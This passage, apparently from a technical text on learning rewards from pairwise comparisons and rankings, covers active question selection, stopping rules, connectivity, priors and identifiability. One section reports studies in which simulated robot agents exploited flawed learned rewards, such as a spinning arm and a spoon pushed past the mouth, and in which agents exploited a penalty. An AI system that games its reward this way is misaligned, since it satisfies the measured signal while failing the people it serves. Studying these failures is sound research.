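If route lengths are limited, no choice of questions avoids the slowdown. Each answer adds $P(1-P)(v \cdot d)^2$ to the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss along a direction $v$. Since $P(1-P)$ is at most 1/4, the curvature grows at most in proportion to the number of answers, so the error can't fall faster than the inverse square root of that number, which is the rate in Zhu and colleagues' bound. Ge and colleagues' algorithm for noisy answers repeats each question and takes the majority answer. Its bound on the number of answers has the same rate, growing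 as $1/\varepsilon^2$ under Bradley–Terry.

### Predicting choices and recovering weights

An active learner picks its own questions, while a passive learner receives pairs drawn from a fixed distribution. Ge and colleagues show that the difference between them depends on whether the goal is to predict future choices or to recover the weights.

Suppose every pair in a data set consists of one route and another that is both slower and wetter. Anyone who dislikes delay and wet floors prefers the first route, however they trade one off against the other. A passive learner will predict every future choice of this kind correctly, but it learns nothing about the trade-off, however many error-free answers it gets. This is essentially the proof that passive learning can fail to recover the weights. An active learner can avoid the problem by asking for a choice between a dry detour and a wet short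 cut.

For prediction, passive learning works well if the answers contain no errors. The number of pairs needed grows in proportion to the number of features and to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the share of future pairs that the learner gets wrong. This holds for any distribution of pairs, as long as the future pairs come from the same distribution.

Noise makes the guarantee fail for some distributions. If the data consist of a single pair that is almost a tie, the person's answers are close to coin flips, and the learner may need an enormous number of them to learn which option is better. Ge and colleagues conclude that no efficient learner exists for all distributions under Bradley–Terry or any other model in which the error rate approaches 50% as the gap between the two options' rewards closes. The result is less worrying than it sounds because it counts every wrong prediction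 equally, even though the worse of two nearly equal routes is almost as good as the better one. Efficient prediction is possible if the distribution spreads the pairs out enough that near-ties are rare.

Passive learning can also recover the weights under Bradley–Terry if the feature differences span the feature space (the condition from an earlier section). The active results require the learner to be able to construct a pair with any feature difference it needs, but a real building may have no two routes that differ by exactly one metre of wet floor and 25 seconds.

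### Counting the possible rankings

A learner may only need the order of a fixed set of items. There are $n!$ ways to order $n$ unrelated items, and each error-free pairwise comparison gives at most one bit of information. Sorting therefore takes at least $\log_2 n!$ comparisons, which grows roughly as $n \log_2 n$.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, show that far fewer comparisons are enough if each item is a known point in $d$-dimensional space and the person ranks items by their distance from an unknown ideal point. Rankings by a weighted sum of features also fit this model. Comparing items $i$ and $j$ then determines which side of the boundary halfway between them the ideal point is on.

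The $n$ items have about $n^2/2$ such boundaries, and $N$ boundaries divide $d$-dimensional space into at most about $N^d/d!$ cells. Each cell corresponds to one ranking, so the number of possible rankings grows only as $n^{2d}$, and the lower bound on comparisons grows as $2d \log_2 n$. The table compares the two rates for $d = 3$. It omits constants that would slightly lower the last column.

| Items | Sorting unrelated items, $\log_2 n!$ | Items in three dimensions, $2d\log_2 n$ |
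|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 20 |
| 100 | 525 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 8,529 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 118,458 | 80 |

To get close to this bound, Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm adds items one at a time in random order and requests a comparison only if earlier answers don't already imply the result. If all possible rankings are equally likely, it needs at most a constant times $d \log n$ comparisons on average. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, it never needed more than twice the lower bound. However, some arrangements can require at least $n - 1$ comparisons even in two dimensions.

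Choosing pairs at random loses nearly all of the saving. For 1,000 items in three dimensions, their theorem implies that random sampling needs at least 79% of all pairs, or about 396,000 comparisons, for even a 50% chance of determining the ranking. The ranking depends on the few boundaries that enclose the ideal point, and a random sample is likely to miss one of them.

When people err independently with a fixed probability $p$ below one half, the algorithm can repeat each question and take a majority vote. The number of repetitions needed grows as $1/(1-2p)^2$. Repetition doesn't help if one person gives the same wrong answer every time. In that case, Jamieson and Nowak compare both items with a third, and if the person prefers $i$ to $k$ and $k$ to $j$, they count a vote for $i$ over $j$. They tested this on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were. With a two-dimensional geometry,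 the method used 14.5% of the pairs and disagreed with 31% of the judgements. The geometry fitted to all the data disagreed with 23%, so much of the error came from the assumption that sounds are points in a plane.

### What a full ranking adds

A ranking of $K$ trajectories has $K!$ possible outcomes, so it can give up to $\log_2 K!$ bits of information. That is 2.6 bits for three trajectories and 9.5 for six, compared with one bit for a pairwise answer. Ranking six trajectories is also more work, because the person has to make about ten comparisons mentally.

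A ranking usually gives well below this maximum because the geometry rules out many orders. For the robot with two weights of known sign, the order of two routes changes at most once as $\theta$ goes from 0° to 90°. Six routes form 15 pairs, so at most 16 of the 720 orders are possible and the ranking gives at most 4 bits. Ten pairwise questions could give 10 bits, because the learner can choose each question based on the earlier answers. Rankings are more useful when there are many features, or when the answers come from people with different goals, as in the work of Myers and colleagues.

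### Choosing the next question

Binary search doesn't carry over directly to noisy answers, which never rule a reward out. Learners therefore keep a belief, meaning a probability for each candidate set of weights, and choose questions by a rule. Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, so most methods consider only the next one:

1. Draw a sample of weight vectors $w$ from the current belief.
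2. For each candidate question $Q$, compute the probability $P(q \mid Q, w)$ that a person with weights $w$ would give each answer $q$. Average over the sample to get the predicted probability $\bar{P}(q)$.
3. Score every question and ask the one with the highest score.
4. Multiply the probability of each $w$ by the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, rescale so that the total is one, and repeat.

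Volume removal scores a question by how much of the belief the answer should remove on average:

$$\sum_q \bar{P}(q)\big(1 - \bar{P}(q)\big) = 1 - \sum_q \bar{P}(q)^2.$$

The score is highest when the learner considers all answers equally likely. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question that shows the same trajectory twice meets this condition. The person picks each copy with probability one half, so the question gets the maximum score but provides no information. In their second example, a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The question splits the range in half, but the person can't tell the two speeds apart.

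Information gain corrects this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty. Write $H$ for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and is 1 for a fair coin. The score is

$$H\big(\bar{P}\big) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H\big(P(\cdot \mid Q, w)\big)\big].$$

The learner can expect to gain a lot of information from a comparison when it can't predict the answer but the person would be sure of it. Suppose the robot's designer considers two rates equally likely, 30 or 90 seconds of delay per metre of wet floor, and the penalty for delay is one point per minute.

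| Question | Chance that the person picks the better route | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same route twice | No better route | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| One minute of delay or one wet metre | 62% | 0.5 | 0.04 bits |
| Six minutes of delay or six wet metres | 95% | 0.5 | 0.72 bits |

Volume removal can't distinguish these questions, while information gain picks the last one.

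Volume removal still works fairly well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to imperfect optimisation, because the search usually stops at some other question before it reaches the highest-scoring one, which is useless. In four simulated tasks, learning was faster with information gain. They also tested both rules on people, with 15 participants in two simulated tasks and 12 in a task with a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule per task. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

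### Limits of information gain

Choosing one question at a time can be far from optimal. Bıyık and colleagues gave a guarantee for this approach, but Bıyık later wrote in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) that information gain lacks adaptive submodularity, the property on which such guarantees depend. Myers and colleagues add that the loss can exceed any constant factor in contrived cases.

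The rule also depends on the preference model correctly predicting which questions are easy. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) keeps information gain but adds a number for each feature in each question to represent how much the person attends to that feature.

A different problem arises when some weights matter more than others. Information gain values a bit about any weight equally, even if that weight affects only a few trajectories. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, instead let the designer choose a measure $f(R_w, R_{w'})$ of how closely two rewards agree, for example on the ranking of trajectories that the robot will face in use. Their method asks the question that should leave the remaining candidates agreeing most:

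$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_q\, \mathbb{E}_{w, w'}\big[f(R_w, R_{w'})\big],$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are independent draws from the belief after answer $q$. In their experiments, this improved on information gain by up to 85% at learning rewards that transfer to a new domain. An older alternative, maximum regret, finds two plausible rewards that would be costly to confuse and asks the person to compare the best trajectory under each. It requires solving a planning problem for every candidate reward.

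Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend asking about near-ties. This differs from the advice to ask easy questions because their goal is to predict the better option in every pair of a fixed set. If the confidence interval for a pair's gap in reward runs from 0.5 to 3, the better option is already clear, even though the interval is wide. An interval from −0.1 to 0.2 is narrower but includes zero, so either option could be better, and the learner should ask about that pair instead. The number of answers needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.01 takes about 10,000 times as many as a gap of 1. Collecting that many answers is hard to justify if the designer only wants good behaviour.

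Recent experiments mostly favour choosing questions actively, though the benefit varies. In a simulated human–robot task, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimates that getting 90% of preferences right took 958 questions when they were chosen at random, 563 when chosen by information gain, and 413 when chosen by the paper's own rule. A linear reward model never reached that accuracy even with the paper's rule, so better questions could not make up for an overly simple model. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tried several rules with five learning methods, and only information gain did at least as well as random questions for all five. For language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) notes that simple baselines can be competitive when a strong pretrained model supplies good candidate answers.

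### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. They prove that this maximises total information minus total penalty, but the proof treats the later questions as fixed in advance. In practice, the answer to one question can also help in choosing the next. The rule ignores this benefit, so it can stop too early.

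It can also stop too late, because it counts information that would not change what the robot does. Suppose the robot only chooses between routes A, B and C, and the person has said they prefer the dry four-minute route A to the wet short cut B. Route C is also dry but slower than A, so A is the best of the three under every remaining set of weights that penalises delay. That one answer is enough to choose the route, but finding the exact rate would take at least six more.

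If the list of trajectories is finite and the judge makes no errors, a learner can check this condition by linear programming. It picks the trajectory $\tau^*$ that looks best. For each alternative $\tau$, it then minimizes $w \cdot (\varphi(\tau^*) - \varphi(\tau))$ over the feasible weights, with their length capped. If none of these minimums is negative, $\tau^*$ is optimal under every remaining reward.

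When answers are noisy, the learner has to weigh the chance of a mistake instead. In the example with two possible rates, 30 and 90 seconds per metre, suppose the person has chosen six minutes of delay over six wet metres. The designer now gives the 90-second rate a probability of 95%, and sending the robot by the dry route scores 0.14 points less on average than choosing a route with the true rate known. Asking the same question again has an information gain of 0.16 bits, but neither answer would give the robot a reason to switch routes, because even a contradictory one would only bring the belief back to 50–50. Two more questions could change the choice, because there is a 4.5% chance that both answers contradict the first. They would be worth about 0.12 points on average for a single trip, so the designer should stop if the burden of asking them is greater than that.

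When to stop asking for comparisons also depends on where the robot will work. In another building, it might have to choose between a dry route and one that is 60 seconds faster but crosses a metre of wet floor. The best route depends on whether a wet metre is worse than a 60-second delay, but the person's preference for A over B showed only that it is worse than a 40-second delay.

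## How does the choice of trajectories leave the task ambiguous?

The delivery robot's designers learn nothing about the value of a parcel if every route they show delivers exactly one, as in the first section. This doesn't matter if the robot will always carry one parcel per run. But if it can later choose between a quick run with one parcel and a slow run with two, the best choice depends on the unknown value of a parcel.

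### Features that change together

Answers can also leave a feature's weight undetermined when the feature varies, if another feature always varies with it. Suppose the robot slows down on wet floor, and in every pair of routes the designers show, each extra minute comes with two extra metres of wet floor. Under Bradley–Terry, even unlimited answers about such pairs determine only the sum $w_{\text{time}} + 2w_{\text{wet}}$. If both true weights are −1, the sum is −3, and many other weights give the same sum. The table applies three of them to the routes from the first section, A (four minutes, dry), B (two minutes, three wet metres) and C (six minutes, dry).

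| Time weight | Wet-floor weight | Best route |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | A |
| −3 | 0 | B |
| 1 | −2 | C |

All three rows predict the person's answers equally well, but each sends the robot a different way. Testing the fit on held-out pairs wouldn't reveal the problem if those pairs follow the same pattern.

A penalty on large weights selects a single answer, but that answer depends on the units. With wet floor measured in metres, the smallest weights that fit are −0.6 for time and −1.2 for wet floor, so the robot would accept a two-minute detour to avoid a metre of wet floor. With wet floor measured in centimetres, the same penalty puts almost all the weight on wet floor, and the robot would accept a detour of 20,000 minutes, or about two weeks, to avoid the same metre.

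With unlimited data, even rare exceptions to the pattern would be enough to separate the two weights, because there would be an unlimited number of them. But if one pair in a hundred breaks the pattern, 10,000 answers include only about 100 that help.

### Connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure how well a set of comparisons covers the situations in which the reward will be used. Let $\tilde{P}$ be the comparison distribution and $Q$ the distribution of items that the reward will have to score in use. For a candidate reward $f$, write $\Delta f$ for the difference between the scores of the two items in a pair. The connectivity degree is

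$$\lambda = \min_{f, g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{P}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_Q(f - g)}.$$

The numerator measures how much two candidate rewards disagree about the pairs the person sees, and the denominator measures how much they disagree in use. If two candidates agree on every pair shown but disagree in use, $\lambda$ is zero.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\lambda$ depends on the direction in which the comparisons vary least relative to the situations in use. If the features are uncorrelated in use and have unit variance, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $d\,d^\top$, where $d$ is the difference in features between the two trajectories in a pair. If every pair differs by one minute and two wet metres, the eigenvalues are 5 and 0, so $\lambda$ is zero. If half of the pairs instead differ only by one minute, $\lambda$ rises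 to 0.38.

When each item has a separate score, connectivity is a property of a graph whose nodes are the items and whose edges are weighted by the share of comparisons that pair the two items. Up to a constant, $\lambda$ is then the Fiedler value of this graph (the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix), which is zero if the graph has disconnected parts.

Suppose the robot has three routes in the north wing of a building and three in the south wing. If the person compares routes only within a wing, the Fiedler value is zero. Adding one pair that links the wings and showing all seven pairs equally often raises it to 0.063. Spreading the comparisons evenly over all 15 possible pairs raises it to 0.4.

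These values matter because Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\Delta \hat{r} - \Delta r^*)^2\big] \lesssim \frac{C_n}{\lambda},$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the learned reward, $r^*$ is the true one, and $C_n$ shrinks as the number of answers $n$ grows. For the same number of answers, the bound on the squared error is therefore about six times larger with the single link between wings than with all 15 pairs. The theorem assumes that people follow Bradley–Terry and that the true reward is among the candidates. $C_n$ also grows steeply with the size of the rewards allowed, because nearly certain answers give little information about the size of a gap.

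### Margin

An error in a learned gap only reverses the order of two items if it is larger than the true gap, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. This gives a bound on accuracy, the share of pairs in use that the learned reward puts in the right order. For any threshold $k$,

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \Pr_Q\big(|\Delta r^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\Delta \hat{r} - \Delta r^*)^2\big]}{k^2}.$$

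For example, if 90% of pairs have a true gap of at least 1 and the average squared error is 0.05, accuracy is at least 85%. Substituting the error bound shows that large margins and high connectivity both raise this lower bound on accuracy.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on 16 artificial items, scored by a small neural network. In one experiment, they kept the order of the scores but spaced them evenly, which widened the smallest gaps. Accuracy rose, especially with few comparisons.

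Another experiment kept the scores fixed and varied how the losing item in each pair was drawn, from mostly very bad items to mostly very good ones. Both extremes gave low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the pairs to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

They also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different language-model preference data set. Each reward model was a linear function of a fixed language model's internal representation of the text. They tested all four on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following data set, after relabelling those pairs with a separate reward model.

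| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, so many of their pairs differ in ways that matter little for the test. SHP gives better accuracy than either despite its smaller margin, which supports the idea that coverage matters. The evidence is weak, because the data sets also differ in who labelled them and how, and UltraFeedback has the advantage of matching the test. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF but no lower accuracy.

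### When the source of a pair determines the label

When no reward fits all the answers, the fitted reward also depends on how often each pair is compared. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is equivalent to minimising the mismatch (a KL divergence) between predicted and actual choice rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Suppose people choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, but split evenly between A and C. If the data contain only the first two pairs, A's fitted reward is two points higher than C's. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, their fitted rewards are almost equal. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would not change either result.

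Designers sometimes produce pairs without asking anyone, by taking the winner from a good source and the loser from a bad one. If the two draws are independent, Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fits perfectly, with

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the frequencies of item $y$ among winners and losers. Suppose a careful robot supplies the winners and takes the north corridor on 60% of its runs, while a careless robot supplies the losers and takes it on 20%. If the runs are otherwise alike, the fit gives the north corridor a reward 1.8 points above the alternative, even if nobody cares which corridor the robot uses. Any habit that is more common in the good source earns a reward in the same way.

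### Accurate reward models that led to bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studied what happens when an agent optimises a reward with this kind of flaw. The paper uses "causal confusion" to mean that a learned reward relies on features correlated with what people want instead of the features that cause their preferences.

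The researchers ran their tests on simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-joint arm has to touch a target. In the other two main tasks, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm. The researchers trained an expert for each task and worsened its behaviour by replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. They then used the task's true reward to rank every pair of the resulting trajectories without error. Sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons.

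The table shows the results for the largest set. Test accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons that the learned reward predicted correctly.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The training algorithm wasn't to blame, because in each task the learned reward gave the failing agent a higher score than the expert.

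In the feeding task, almost all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front. Let $x$ be the spoon's position along the line through the mouth, with negative values in front and zero at the mouth. The true reward for position behaves like $-|x|$, which equals $x$ everywhere in front of the mouth. A learned reward of $x$ therefore ranks nearly all the training trajectories correctly. But this reward keeps rising beyond the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

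The Reacher arm learned to spin. Its true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force used, but fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. This bonus had little effect on the rewards assigned to the training trajectories, but a spinning arm moves so fast that the bonus outweighs the penalty for missing the target.

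More comparisons helped only partly. In the feeding task, success rose from 6% to 44% to 60% across the three data sizes. In itch scratching, it never exceeded 2%. The number of comparisons also overstates the variety of the data, because the 52,326 pairs all come from 324 trajectories generated in the same way. Unlimited data of this kind could in principle correct the error, because random behaviour would eventually put the spoon behind the head. But such trajectories are rare, and a reward model can predict nearly all the comparisons correctly while misjudging the ones that include these trajectories.

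Tien and colleagues then varied the setup to see what made the problem better or worse. Removing irrelevant features greatly improved results on Reacher. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the reward needs. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded 99% of the time.

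Errors in the answers also made behaviour worse, although test accuracy stayed high. This is consistent with the earlier theorem that Bradley–Terry errors make a reward easier to identify, because the theorem assumes unlimited answers, which reveal the choice rate for each pair, while each pair here had only one label.

HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was a partial exception. With the two larger data sets, the expert scored about as high as the trained agent, or higher, under the learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

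The later work supports the explanation that poor coverage causes these failures. It also shows why test accuracy was misleading. The test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, whereas Pukdee and colleagues define accuracy and connectivity relative to the situations in use. But they measured how well a reward orders pairs, not how an agent behaves after optimising it. Their analysis could predict the spinning arm only if $Q$ included spinning, and designers may not know that an agent will spin until they have trained it on the flawed reward.

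One solution is to train an agent, show people what it does, update the reward and repeat. Someone who saw the arm spinning could then rank it below an arm that reaches the target. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting data in rounds or choosing questions actively, but they tested this only in a preliminary way. (A later section covers asking people for the reasons behind their choices.)

### A fixed set of rankings that favours the wrong action

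Even a few correct rankings can mislead a method that has no way to ask for more. Kim and colleagues prove this for T-REX, the method from the first section that learns from ranked demonstrations, using a task with one state and three actions. Action 1 is worth 1, and the other two are worth nothing. There are four demonstrators:

- One always takes action 1.
- Two take action 2 nearly always and action 1 occasionally, say 2% of the time.
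- One always takes action 3.

In the data, each of the first three demonstrators ranks above the last. All three rankings are correct, but none compares the best demonstrator with the two who mostly take action 2.

The fit uses rewards that are non-negative and sum to one, and it scores each demonstrator by average reward. Any reward on action 3 lowers the probability of all three rankings, so action 3 gets zero and the other two actions share the total. Two of the rankings favour action 2 and one favours action 1, so the fit gives action 2 a reward of 1 and action 1 a reward of 0. These rewards give the three rankings a joint probability of 26%, compared with 19% for the true rewards. An agent trained on the fitted rewards always takes action 2, which is worthless.

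Repeating the same rankings doesn't help, because it multiplies the evidence for both actions equally. With only one demonstrator who mostly takes action 2, the fit would split the reward about evenly between the first two actions. Adding one comparison between the best demonstrator and one of these two would help much more, giving action 1 a reward of about 0.9.

Requiring the rewards to sum to one also contributes to the mistake. If each reward could be anything from 0 to 1, the fit would give actions 1 and 2 a reward of 1 each. That tie would correctly reflect that the rankings don't determine which action is better.

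The method of Kim and colleagues avoids the error, but it uses extra information from the designer about how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. In this example, the designer declares the first demonstrator optimal, which settles the question. The example therefore shows that rankings can be too sparse, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

Kim and colleagues also propose a cautious rule for actions that no demonstrator took. It keeps only rewards under which each such action is worse than the best available one by at least a margin $\delta$. A policy that spends a share $q$ of its discounted time on these actions then falls short of the best return by at least $\delta q - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest shortfall declared for any demonstrator. The rule would discourage behaviour like the spinning arm, but also a good route that no demonstrator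 tried. Tien and colleagues had earlier found that penalising agents for leaving the training data made performance worse, because the agents exploited the penalty.

### Comparisons from several environments

Sometimes the environment prevents the necessary comparison. If a building has only one parcel shelf and the robot can carry one parcel, no real trajectory delivers two. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave ambiguity that a second environment would resolve.

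The theorem applies to rewards that are weighted sums of features. Suppose the second environment allows a feature difference that isn't a linear combination of those in the first. Then the first environment's differences don't span the feature space, so by the condition from an earlier section, some changes to the weights leave every ranking in the first environment the same. A large enough change of this kind can reverse a ranking in the second. For the robot, this could be a change to the parcel weight. The theorem guarantees that some pair of trajectories in the second environment is ranked wrongly, but the best route may stay the same.

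To see how much the layout matters, Larian and colleagues sampled 200 small grids, each with six cells of two types. For each grid, they found all the weights under which the optimal behaviour stays optimal. Some layouts left a thin wedge of possible weights, while others left a much larger region, even though every layout had complete data.

They also measured how the feasible region shrinks with the query budget, using one grid with two features and budgets from 1 to 20. They repeated each budget with 100 random sets of queries. Optimal demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget, and the region shrank little after the first demonstration. Comparisons left a wide region at first, but one nearly as small as that from demonstrations by 15 to 20 queries. Two other kinds of feedback, corrections to a trajectory and emergency stops, levelled off with much larger regions.

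With unlimited error-free data, comparisons leave the smallest region of the four, because they can also rank two bad trajectories or two trajectories with different starts. The advantage of demonstrations at small budgets may be less useful than it looks, since a demonstration has to be optimal and counts as one query however hard it is to give.

Larian and colleagues then tested a method that picks environments before questions. It lists every inequality on the weights that feedback in any training environment could provide, repeatedly adds the environment that contributes the most new inequalities, and then chooses questions in the same way. They compared this method with spreading the same number of questions at random, and tested the learned rewards in 10 environments held out from a set of 50.

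In one set of grids, the method produced optimal behaviour in every held-out environment, while random questions did not. In a second set, where the agent has to avoid lava, the method came close to optimal. Random pairs did poorly there because the two trajectories in a pair rarely differed in how much lava the agent touched, the feature with by far the largest weight. With comparisons, the method used between six and eight environments on average, only slightly fewer than random selection, so its advantage came mostly from which environments and questions it chose.

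These results show how much well-chosen comparisons can achieve, but designers can't apply the method directly because it assumes a teacher who knows the true reward and never makes a mistake. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can still check which feature differences each environment allows, since these don't depend on the reward.

### Imagined trajectories

Designers can also break correlations by describing trajectories that never happened. They could ask whether the person prefers two parcels in four minutes to one parcel in three minutes, even if no robot can carry two. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) develops this idea for settings where running the real system is slow or dangerous.

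Their method uses language models to propose a short list of features and a plausible range for each feature's total over a trajectory. An imagined trajectory is a list of these totals, each drawn independently from its range, so minutes and wet metres no longer rise together, and the parcel total varies too. From many candidate pairs, the method selects for ranking the one on which the still-plausible reward functions disagree most. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, because the researchers expect such pairs to be easier to judge.

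Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each. The score was the rank correlation between the learned and true rewards on 500 real trajectories, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With 2,000 noisy comparisons, the method scored 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin rewards. When it used the simulator's raw variables instead of the proposed features, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07. They explain that many raw variables are irrelevant, and the method wastes questions on them because their weights differ between candidate rewards. Independent variation therefore helps only if the list of features is short and relevant.

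The method needed far fewer comparisons than a standard neural network trained on real trajectories. But it also used simpler features, a linear reward and actively chosen questions, while the network was trained on random pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that imagined trajectories are better than real ones.

The simulated labels also favour the method. The true rewards apply only to real transitions, so the researchers fitted a second model to the true ranking of the 500 test trajectories and used it to label the imagined ones. The labels therefore contained information from the test set. When an imagined trajectory combined features in a way that no real trajectory resembled, its label was also an extrapolation that could not be checked against a true answer.

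In other experiments, a language model supplied the labels instead of people, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason well about trajectories that could not physically occur. One reason for doubt is the problem from an earlier section, that people's beliefs about what happens next affect how they judge a clip. Suppose a health official compares two imagined epidemics with the same number of critical cases, one under a strict lockdown and one with no restrictions. The official may prefer the strict lockdown because cases would normally fall afterwards, even though the question is meant to be only about the totals shown. The learner would then infer that lockdowns are good in themselves.

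People who see only a list of totals also can't react to anything the list omits. If the list reads "one parcel, four minutes, no wet floor", they won't know that the delivery robot blocked a fire exit. Someone watching a video of the trajectory might notice this and rank it lower, which would at least give the designers a surprising answer to investigate.

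## What can a prior settle that rankings cannot?

Nobody needs to ask whether a delivery robot should deliver parcels. Rankings of routes A, B and C fit the weights $(-10, -1, -1)$, which make the robot avoid deliveries, exactly as well as $(10, -1, -1)$, but any designer would reject the first set at once. A prior lets the learner use this kind of knowledge. It gives each candidate reward $R$ a probability $P(R)$ before anyone sees the rankings, and Bayes' rule combines this with the recorded answers $D$:

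$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(D \mid R')\,P(R')}.$$

The likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ is the probability of those answers if $R$ is the true reward. The result, $P(R \mid D)$, is the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proposed this approach in 2007, using an expert's actions as the evidence (*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, 2018). For rankings, the likelihood is usually a product of Bradley–Terry probabilities.

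The denominator cancels when we compare two candidates:

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)}.$$

If the two rewards predict different answers, the likelihood ratio can grow until it outweighs the prior. The prior then affects only how many answers the learner needs. If they predict the same answers, the ratio is always 1, so the answers never change the prior odds between them.

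### Saving questions

Suppose a robot could have any one of 101 tasks, and a person will correctly answer any yes-or-no question about which task it is. If all the tasks are equally likely, the robot must learn $\log_2 101 = 6.66$ bits. Each answer gives at most one bit, and the best sequence of questions takes 6.7 answers on average.

Now suppose that one task has a probability of 90% and the other hundred have 0.1% each. The uncertainty falls to

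$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 100 \times 0.001\log_2 0.001 = 1.13 \text{ bits}.$$

If the learner starts by asking whether the favourite is the right task, it needs 1.7 answers on average, and 7.7 when the favourite is wrong. As long as the answers are error-free, starting with a wrong favourite adds only about one question.

### Ties that answers cannot break

Rankings cannot separate the two parcel weights, because every answer about A, B and C is equally likely under both. A designer who starts with odds of 99 to 1 for the sensible one still has odds of 99 to 1 after a million answers. The invariance partition from an earlier section groups rewards that the answers cannot distinguish. The answers determine how much probability each group receives, and the prior determines how that probability is divided within the group.

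A posterior probability of 99% looks the same whether it comes from the evidence or the prior, but rerunning the calculation with a different prior would reveal the source. If the designer had started at 50–50, the probability of the sensible weights would still be 50% after the same million answers.

A prior can also turn answers about one feature into beliefs about another. Suppose the robot is equally likely to work in a hospital, where a parcel is worth 30 points and a wet metre is as bad as 90 seconds of delay, or in an office, where the figures are 10 points and 30 seconds. The person chooses six minutes of delay over six wet metres. With a penalty of one point per minute and Bradley–Terry errors, this raises the probability of the hospital to 95%, and with it the probability that a parcel is worth 30 points. But the question had nothing to do with parcels. The inference depends on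 an assumed link between floors and parcels that no comparison of this kind could test. (The next section considers whether data from other tasks can supply such links.)

### The cost of a wrong prior

Suppose the prior favours a single rival over the true reward by 99 to 1. The two rewards predict opposite answers to every question, and the person's answers are right 75% of the time. Each right answer multiplies the odds of the true reward by $0.75/0.25 = 3$, and each wrong answer divides them by 3. The true reward becomes more probable than the rival once right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than $\log_3 99 \approx 4.18$, which means by at least five. This lead grows by half an answer per question on average, so reaching five takes ten answers on average.

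The number of answers needed grows surprisingly slowly as the prior odds become more extreme. Odds of a million to one take only about 25 answers to cancel. Noisier answers increase the number much more. If they are right only 55% of the time, cancelling the original odds of 99 to 1 takes about 229.

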